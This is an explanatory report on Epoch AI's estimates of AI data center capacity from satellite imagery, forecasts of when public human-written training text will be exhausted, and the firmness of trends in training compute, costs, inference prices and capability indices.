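These datasets partly depend on each other. For example, Epoch AI bases its figure for xAI's chips on analysis of xAI's data centers, and it uses ownership data to guess which chips a data center contains. To avoid circular reasoning, it uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its data center analysis. Agreement between two of its datasets is still weaker evidence than agreement with an outside source.

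Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power demand of all tracked chips at over 10 gigawatts, but this figure excludes the rest of the servers and the buildings. Elsewhere, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for servers and other computing equipment, and then by at least 1.2 for cooling and other building loads. With these overheads included, the same chips would need over 20 gigawatts. A ministry planning power supply should start from the larger number.

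### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports and social media, and sometimes by accident. While looking for one of Meta's sites, its staff came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. In overhead images, an AI data center can look like a warehouse, but it usually has cooling equipment around it or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application usually gives the number of generators and the capacity of each.

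Cooling equipment is useful because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The staff count the cooling units in a high-resolution image and measure their fans, then estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

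*IT power* is the capacity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, the staff saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The two figures are close, but Epoch AI has found a true cooling capacity for only two sites. Where it had some other reference value, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value, but the staff had tuned the model partly on the same data. More generally, Epoch AI expects a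 figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 500 megawatts means roughly 360 to 700.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

To convert megawatts to chips, Epoch AI needs to know which type of chip a site uses. If nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. A chip rated at 1,000 watts needs about 1,740 watts once the rest of the computing equipment is included, so 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 57,000 of them. This estimate assumes that the owner has filled the building.

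### A worked example: Colossus 2

The evidence for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is better than for most sites. An image from September 8, 2025 shows 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that does similar work, had counted 119 chillers two weeks earlier in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* and also arrived at about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later reported in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that the first group of chips had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power".

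Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats the 210 megawatts as the servers' power, and the standard method adds 14% for other computing equipment. The remaining inputs are the chip's peak speed of 5×10¹⁵ operations per second and a standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 210 MW × 1.14 | 239 MW |
| Computing power | 110,000 × 5×10¹⁵ ÷ 1.979×10¹⁵ | 278,000 H100-equivalents |
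| Capital cost | 0.239 GW × $38 billion | $9.1 billion |

The chillers in the September image would support about 16% less than 239 megawatts. That is within the method's usual error, and the company may have added more chillers before the chips started running in October. Epoch AI repeated the calculation as the site grew, and by mid-June 2026 its estimate was 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The filing gives only "over 400" megawatts and "at least 220,000" processors for the latest expansion included in those totals, so both are closer to minimums than to best guesses.

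In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI's imagery showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX's own filing supports the lower figure, since the first two groups of chips it lists total 430 megawatts and Epoch AI dates the second group to April.

Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI and Oracle site in Texas, is also close to another published figure. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and chose 147. Its total for the site is 824 megawatts of IT power. The Tom's Hardware article *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, which covers SemiAnalysis's research, gives about 820, though both figures may rest on the same company disclosures.

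### Which site is the largest?

The latest ranking, from November 30, 2026, puts Colossus 2 first. These are Epoch AI's top five by IT power:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
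| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Other Epoch AI pages have named New Carlisle, the Indiana site where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, as the largest data center. One Epoch AI summary still does, listing it at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. Those numbers match the site in spring 2026, when it had 910 megawatts of IT power, and the 1.1 gigawatts appears to be total facility power. Colossus 2 overtook it in June with 946 megawatts. New Carlisle reached 1,037 megawatts in October and ranked first again in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the staff updated on November 6.

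Which data center ranked first also depended on the measure. On November 27, Epoch AI still had New Carlisle first by electrical power but Colossus 2 first by computing power, because Colossus 2's newer Nvidia chips do more arithmetic per watt than New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips. Three days later, the estimate for Colossus 2 was 300 megawatts higher, which put it first on both measures. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin ranks first by planned capacity, with a projected 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

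New Carlisle's rise to the top of the power ranking in October was based partly on a forecast. Like many Amazon data centers, the site has no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists two more buildings as operational from October 19. That date comes from a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete, plus four months because other equipment was unfinished. The latest satellite image, from June 3, showed the buildings still under construction.

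*Data Centers 2026*, a comparison by the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. It is hard to find out why they differ. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, and Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze satellite images. Colossus 2 currently leads by about 20% in power, which is a small margin given that the estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4.

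### What the methods miss

The tracker opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late November 2026 it covered 99 sites, and on December 3 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. The 90% range is wide, from 30% to 79%, because the calculation divides the estimated capacity of the sites by the estimated number of chips sold. Most of the sites are in the United States. Data centers below about 100 megawatts are easier to miss and may account for much of the remainder.

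The tracker has less data on China. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* still listed Chinese data centers among the projects that would need larger donations. By November, the staff had analyzed Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power at the time, and is between 5% and 6% of the latest estimate for Colossus 2. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press report on the analysis, the staff compared the site's cooling capacity (286 megawatts across four cooling buildings) with the capacity of its substation (304 megawatts) and its backup generators (230 megawatts).

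Satellite images can therefore work in China when the staff know where to look, but estimating the number of chips from a building's power capacity is less reliable there. According to Xataka, China's data centers are short of chips rather than electricity. A building with enough power for 100,000 chips may contain far fewer, and satellite images would not show the difference. If Huawei had filled only half the space, the real figure would be about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

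Smuggled and rented chips also make national totals uncertain. A smuggled chip is included in Nvidia's revenue because someone first bought it legally, so it is counted correctly in the worldwide total but under the wrong country. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia adds nothing to the count of chips in China. For ChinaTalk, one author counted the chips that China could have obtained, and another estimated how many its AI models would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese users access remotely. ChinaTalk expresses confidence in the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because little is known about smuggling and remote access.

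Military use is even harder to see. Nvidia's revenue would include a defense ministry's purchases along with everyone else's, but a secret site might have no press coverage or public permits. If Epoch's staff found the building anyway, they could estimate its power from the cooling equipment, but they couldn't tell who was using the chips or for what.

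## How much human-written text is left for training AI?

Developers need more text to train larger language models, and the amount they use has been growing much faster than the amount people write. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. If current trends continue, it expects a training run to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Both figures come from *Will we run out of data?*, a paper with two quite different versions. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out around 2024. In the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) kept the main title but changed much of the method and moved the median date to 2028.

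Here, "running out" of text means that a dataset already contains everything usable, so the next one can't be much larger. A developer can still use the same text to train its next model.

### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

The 2024 calculation starts with the number of pages in Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated from word frequencies. If a word appears on 1% of pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index probably has about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They took the result counts from Google's interface for programmers. Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words, so using it would have roughly halved the estimate.

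| Step | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 250 billion | |
| Text per page | 7,000 bytes, at about 4 bytes per token | 440 trillion tokens |
| Share good enough for training | 10–40% | 44–175 trillion |
| Times a model can usefully train on the same text | 3–5 | 130–875 trillion |

The paper's own figure for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, probably because it combines whole ranges rather than single values. Its final estimate of about 300 trillion is close to the last row of the table and has a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

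The quality adjustment removes material such as spam and boilerplate. Cleaning the FineWeb web dataset kept about 15% of its original tokens, which is within the assumed range. The adjustment for reuse relies on a 2023 experiment in which models trained on the same text several times and learned almost as much from the repeats. The 300 trillion tokens include this reuse, so dividing by three to five gives 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

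### When demand catches up

The supply grows slowly. The 2022 version estimated that all online text grew by about 7% a year. The size of Google's index has fluctuated over the past decade without clearly growing, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google keeps the index at a fixed size to save money.

The 2024 version combines two projections of demand. The first extends the historical trend, in which the largest datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The second is based on training compute, which has been growing about fourfold a year. For a given amount of compute, developers get the best results from about 20 tokens per parameter, so they should increase parameters and text together. Compute depends on the product of the two, so developers with four times the compute should use twice the text, and datasets would double each year.

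These numbers are enough to roughly reproduce the forecast. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, one of the largest datasets known at the time. The estimated stock was 20 times as large. If datasets grew from Llama 3's size by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would match the stock in late 2027. If they doubled each year, they would match it in the second half of 2028.

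The wide range of the stock estimate affects the date less than one might expect. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens and the faster growth rate, the date would be mid-2026. With 1,000 trillion and the slower rate, it would be spring 2030. The published range is wider because future growth is uncertain. It is an 80% interval, so Villalobos and colleagues allow a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

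### Smaller models trained on more text

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a developer also pays for computation whenever someone uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. Developers therefore often *overtrain*, meaning they train a smaller model on more text, with more than 20 tokens per parameter.

For example, Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, so its 15 trillion tokens come to 214 per parameter, about 11 times the recommended ratio. With the same compute, Meta could have trained a model over three times as large, with about 230 billion parameters, on less than a third of the text, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

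In general, the text needed for a given amount of compute rises with the square root of the overtraining factor. If datasets double each year, a developer that needs ten times as much text will reach the limit a little over three years earlier. This matches the dates in the 2024 version:

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Text needed for the same compute | Whole stock in use by |
|---|---|---|---|
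| None | 20 | 1× | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 2.2× | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 10× | 2025 |

Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining by a factor of 100 could be the most profitable choice if customers were sensitive enough to price and quality. But 2025 has passed, and no developer is known to have used 300 trillion tokens, so developers either did not overtrain their largest models this heavily or have not disclosed it.

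Developers can also train ever larger models on the same text. The paper estimates that this could keep progress going, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years before it stopped helping. It would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and the resulting models would be expensive to run.

### How the 2022 forecast compares

The 2022 version treated high-quality text as a mix of filtered web pages and curated sources such as books, scientific papers and code. The team estimated how much text the curated sources contained, assumed these sources made up 30–50% of a good dataset, and scaled up to a total of about nine trillion words.

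| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Main source | Even mix of web text and curated text | Carefully filtered web text |
| Allowance for reuse | None | 3–5 times |
| Past growth of datasets | About 1.7× a year | 2.4× a year |
| Median date | 2024 | 2028 |

Two research findings account for most of the increase in the stock. The first was that models trained on well-filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections, which made the stock about five times larger. The second was that models can usefully train on the same text more than once, which according to Villalobos and colleagues increased the stock by another factor of two to five. In April 2024, Sevilla told Semafor that the team had "become a bit more optimistic" because broader kinds of data might still be useful.

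A stock 30 times larger moved the median date by only four years, because datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year become 30 times larger in about that time.

The 2022 forecast was roughly right about when training datasets would exceed its estimate of ten trillion usable tokens, but wrong about the consequence. Llama 3's dataset passed that size in April 2024, and developers went on to use larger datasets. The estimate was wrong about which text was good enough to use.

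The team was much less worried about a data shortage than its headline projection suggested. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary on Epoch AI's website, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but called their assumptions of unchanged trends and no major innovations in data efficiency "unrealistic". They also polled some of the staff, who put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

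### Other sources of data

The usual objection to the forecast is that developers can find more data elsewhere. How long that would delay the date when the stock runs out depends on how fast training datasets grow. If they grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months, and a tenfold increase delays it by only about two and a half years.

By this measure, private text adds little. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens and Twitter 17 trillion. They extrapolated from several platforms to estimate that all text behind logins totals roughly 760 trillion tokens, though the totals implied by individual platforms ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion. They expected this text to delay the date by a couple of years at most, and instant messages to delay it by less than another year. Using private messages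 would also raise legal problems, and the companies that hold them compete with one another.

Blocking and copyright, by contrast, reduce the usable supply, since the 300 trillion tokens include text that developers may not be allowed to use. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) describes research by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found a sharp increase in the number of websites that block AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages). Such restrictions had previously covered under 3% of the tokens in the best and most-used web sources.

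Epoch AI argued in August 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total by much, because most individual writers can't afford to sue and large publishers can sell licenses. Losing a third of the stock would bring the date forward by only five or six months. The loss could still matter more than this suggests, because the copyright holders of books and reputable news are the most likely to enforce their rights.

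Epoch AI has raised its estimate of how much training data images and video could add. The 2024 paper counted an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens of text and concluded that including them would not meaningfully change the result. Two months later, Epoch AI estimated that text, images, video and audio together could supply between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggested that such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030.

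The conversion rate is largely a guess. One model encodes an image as 1,024 tokens, while some methods need only 32. The numbers also do not show whether a model can learn from a video what it would otherwise have learned from a book, and there is little research on that.

*Synthetic data*, which AI systems generate, could in principle remove the limit. It works best where a computer can check the answers, as with code that has to pass a test. A developer can generate many attempts and train only on the correct ones. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or over 36 trillion a year, though most of that was presumably unsuitable for training.

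Synthetic data has two main problems. Generating it takes compute, and Epoch AI estimated that a developer relying on it would need about twice as much in total. Models can also deteriorate when they train on other models' output, because errors carry over. Semafor cites an experiment in which this happened to a language model that Meta released in 2022. Filtering may prevent this deterioration, but the evidence is much better for mathematics and programming than for subjects where answers are hard to check.

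Another objection is that developers may need less human-written text as they shift toward reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only tens of millions of human-written tokens to train the reasoning abilities of its R1 model. From these, the model generated trillions of tokens. If developers use more of their compute this way, training compute could keep growing after datasets of human text stop growing. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto told Fortune (2024), more broadly, that developers don't necessarily need to train ever larger models.

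### The forecast in late 2026

Known datasets are still well below 300 trillion tokens. In Epoch AI's table of training datasets, Meta's Llama 4 models have 30 trillion tokens, some of which probably represent images, and Alibaba's Qwen3 has 36 trillion. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, a year after Llama 3, with a dataset 2.4 times as large. At that growth rate, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027.

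The table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, which would be half of the estimated stock. That figure is doubtful, because the same table gives only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day. Epoch AI may have worked backward from an estimate of training compute, in which case the figure could include text that the model generated during reinforcement learning.

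The comparison with 300 trillion tokens may also make the remaining supply look larger than it is. That figure includes reuse, while the 2022 paper counted only distinct data when it measured datasets. If the current table follows the same rule, Qwen3's dataset should be compared with the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. It would then be equal to 36% to 60% of the usable supply, assuming it is all public and written by people.

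Epoch AI now gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year for language datasets on its page, but doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 2.4. At the 3.7 rate, the largest datasets would have reached 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026. The table can't confirm whether this has happened, because its latest model is from August 2025.

The 2025 report also gives no firm date, stating in one place that public text could plausibly run out before 2027 and in another that it could run out before 2030. It uses the 2024 paper's range for the stock of text. It expresses more confidence that a shortage of text won't stop training compute from growing before 2030, as long as either synthetic data or images and video prove useful enough.

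Epoch AI does not appear to have published a new estimate of the stock since 2024. In late November 2026, the recent work listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page was mostly about chips, data centers and the cost of running models. The Stanford AI Index has continued to repeat the 2026–2032 range, according to a commentary by Data Stewards.

A contributor to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online forum discussion, thinks a shortage of text could plausibly be a problem at 2026 levels of compute and probably will be by 2028–2030, but isn't confident that text will run out by 2030. Most public research on how much models can learn from a given amount of text dates from when researchers assumed they would always have more. AI companies may have found ways to use text more efficiently since then, and they publish much less of their research than they used to.

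## Which trends does Epoch AI draw from its data, and how firm are they?

Officials planning several years ahead often need growth rates more than totals. Epoch AI publishes growth rates for training compute, training costs, the price of using a model, and overall capability. The compute rate fits the largest known models well, but the evidence stops in mid-2025. The other rates are less certain because they come from fewer models or depend heavily on the task.

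### Fitting a growth rate

Epoch AI estimates how fast training compute is growing from a chosen set of models, usually the frontier models. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute by release date. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the line's slope gives the growth rate.

Two models can illustrate how the growth rate is calculated. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took about 5×10²⁵. The base-10 logarithm of compute rose by 2.2 in 3.5 years, or 0.63 a year, so compute grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year between these two models (10^0.63 ≈ 4.3).

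The real fits use many more models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* uses 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. Epoch AI's staff got the range around each rate by bootstrapping, which means drawing models at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, fitting the line again, and doing this many times to see how much the slope varies. The range shows how much the rate depends on which models happen to be in the data. It doesn't cover the choice of dates or definitions, or a bias that grows over time, such as increasingly poor estimates for closed models.

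### Why the published rates differ

The May 2024 analysis alone contains rates from 3.3 to 9.5 times a year:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | From 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable | From February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Frontier | From 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
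| Frontier, with both AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The highest rate comes from a trend line that begins in 2017, when language models were small, so it includes the years they spent catching up with the largest AI systems. They caught up around 2020, and after that the largest language models grew at about the same pace as other frontier systems.

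The two AlphaGo systems, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, used very large amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward. Epoch AI leaves them out because they are not typical of modern machine learning, which is reasonable. But the growth rates with and without them each fall outside the other's 90% range, so this decision matters more than the sampling error.

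The estimated growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. In 2022 the team defined it by comparing each model's compute with the average for models from around the same time. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives growth of 3.7× a year since 2010, while the top-ten definition gives 5.3×. The rate stays between 5.15× and 5.44× for any cutoff from the top five to the top 20. In a separate study of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI got similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019.

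Frontier growth slowed around 2018. Andrew Lohn found the same slowdown in 2023 using Epoch AI's data and a different definition of the frontier. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that growth slowed because early experiments used much less computing power than was available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

The rates that Epoch AI recommends are closer together than this table suggests. The 2022 paper's rate was about 4× a year, and in its 2024 analysis Epoch AI recommends 4–5× for both notable and frontier models. Its July 2026 summary gives a rate of about 5× (90% range 4–6×) for frontier language models since 2020, which means doubling roughly every five months.

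### What a small difference does over five years

Suppose the largest training run keeps growing from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025:

| Growth per year | Growth over five years | Largest run in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1,024× | 5×10²⁹ FLOP |
| 5× | 3,125× | 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP |
| 6× | 7,776× | 3.9×10³⁰ FLOP |

After five years, the two ends of Epoch AI's current range for growth in training compute differ by a factor of nearly eight. The projected dates for reaching a given level of compute differ less, and at 5× a year the largest training run would reach 5×10²⁹ FLOP only about eight months earlier than at 4×. Forecasts of when models will pass a given level of compute are therefore firmer than forecasts of how much compute they will use in a given year.

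### How the compute rate has held up

Epoch AI checked its 4–5× rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. This gave 1–3×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4–8×10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, consistent with its estimates of 2×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵. Both models were in the data used to calculate the rate, so the match proves little. Using only models from before June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates would have given a range of 8×10²⁴ to 7×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which includes the estimate but is too wide to be much use.

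Grok 4 is a fairer test, since xAI released it over a year after the analysis. The next table projects from GPT-3 to July 2025 at Epoch AI's rates and at the two older rates that the volunteers set out to check in 2022.

| Rate | Growth per year | Projected largest run | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 11.5× | 8×10²⁸ FLOP | About 160 times too high |
| Later analysis with seven newer models | 1.4× | 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP | About 300 times too low |
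| Epoch AI, low end | 4× | 3.6×10²⁶ FLOP | About 30% too low |
| Epoch AI, high end | 5× | 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP | About twice as high |

The actual growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 works out to 4.3× a year. The Grok 4 estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, but over five years that would only change the rate to between 3.4× and 5.3×. In 2020, Epoch AI's rate would have given an official a far closer forecast than either alternative.

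The trend since then is much less clear. At 4–5× a year, the largest run should have reached about 2×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but Grok 4's was still the largest known. Growth may have slowed, or larger runs may have gone undisclosed.

Compute growth may slow for two reasons. Developers may choose smaller training runs, as OpenAI probably did when it followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The frontier rate captures such decisions poorly, because a model outside the top ten is left out of the sample and can't lower the trend. Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts compute growth since 2020 at 4.8× a year, attributes about a third of it to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If a third is right, growth would fall to about 2.8× a year once runs stopped getting longer. However, the paper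 also reports that runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year, which would account for only a fifth of the growth and leave 3.4×.

Chip supply supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the computing power used in the largest training run grew 5× a year, the run would have to use double the share of the world's chips each year or last longer. That can continue for a while, but not indefinitely, because a single run uses a small share of the chips today.

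### Training costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0–3.1×. This cost includes energy and each run's share of the chips' purchase price, as does one of the two cost estimates for Grok 4. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives 2.5× a year, though here too both methods rely on the same chip-hours. The sample is also small, at 45 frontier models according to Epoch AI.

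In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5× a year, which is above the top of the 2024 range. The older rate wasn't necessarily wrong, because the newer one may cover a later period or other kinds of cost. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. From that starting point, a single run in 2030 would cost about $39 billion if costs grew at the older rate of 2.4× a year, and about $257 billion at 3.5×. A finance ministry should treat these figures as a reason to expect growth to slow at some point, rather than as forecasts.

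Comparing the compute and cost trends gives a rough check on both. If compute grows 5× a year and cost grows 2.4×, a dollar buys about twice as much training compute each year. If cost grows 3.5× instead, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much. Both results are possible, but they imply quite different rates of progress in chips, so an official who combines a compute rate with a cost rate should make sure they cover the same years.

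### The price of using a model

Developers pay to train models, and most government departments pay per token to use them. Epoch AI tracks how the price of a fixed level of performance changes over time. It finds that this price has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance.

Price declines ranging from 9× to 900× a year vary too widely to treat as a single trend. At 9× a year, work that cost $1 million would cost about $12,000 two years later. At 900×, it would cost $1.23, so a decline that fast can presumably last only a short time after a capability first appears. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a more cautious estimate, that the price of equivalent performance fell by more than ten times between April 2023 and March 2025.

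Other researchers find smaller declines when they measure something closer to what users pay in total. Erol and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of obtaining a correct answer, which also depends on how many tokens a model generates and how often it is wrong. They found that this cost fell 24.5× a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and only 3.2× a year on AIME 2024, a harder set. These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's, because a model with a lower price per token can use many more tokens to solve a problem.

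Falling prices also reflect a mix of causes, which may include cheaper ways to run models, better chips, and lower profits due to competition. Only buyers content with last year's performance save money, so a department that always switches to the best model may pay as much as before. Epoch AI doesn't claim to know whether the declines will continue. In January 2026, it listed that question among the investigations it would start if it found a funder.

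### Algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Better training methods and cleaner data reduce that amount over time. This matters for rules based on training compute, because a new model just below a threshold can be as capable as a model from a few years earlier that was far above it.

The usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, but the range runs from 1.8 to 5.3. Over five years, it would fall by a factor of about 20 at the low end and about 4,000 at the high end.

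Comparing individual models shows why this is hard to measure. GPT-4, from March 2023, and Qwen2-72B, a Chinese model from June 2024, have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took seven times as much compute, which implies that the compute needed for that score fell by a factor of nearly 5 a year. If the speculative estimate for GPT-4 is off by a factor of three in either direction, the annual factor could be anything from 2 to 11.

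Developers also differ in how efficiently they train models at any one time. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B came out two months apart in 2024 with nearly identical scores, yet Llama took about five times as much compute. Two months is too short for training to become five times more efficient, so a reliable estimate of the rate of improvement needs many models. Even then, the estimate depends on how the analysis separates better methods from larger scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate from benchmark scores and gets results consistent with earlier work, which makes the general size of the effect more credible.

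### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor measure of capability over several years. Once the leading models all score near 100%, its scores no longer distinguish them, and researchers move on to harder benchmarks that older models never took. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI launched the index in October 2025, using a method from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which Google DeepMind had commissioned.

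The method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Suppose one model took benchmarks A and B, and another took B and C. Their results on B show which model is stronger. Their results on A and C then show how hard those benchmarks are compared with B, even though no model took all three. The index does this for all models and benchmarks at once, using the formula:

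expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as models improve. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 points.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
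|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the observed scores, and reports a 90% range for each model. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common scale. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so errors in Epoch AI's compute estimates can't affect it.

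The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and every other score is relative to these two. A ten-point gain should mean about the same anywhere on the scale, but a score of 150 is not "15% better" than 130. To make the units more concrete, Epoch AI compares them with the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of that horizon.

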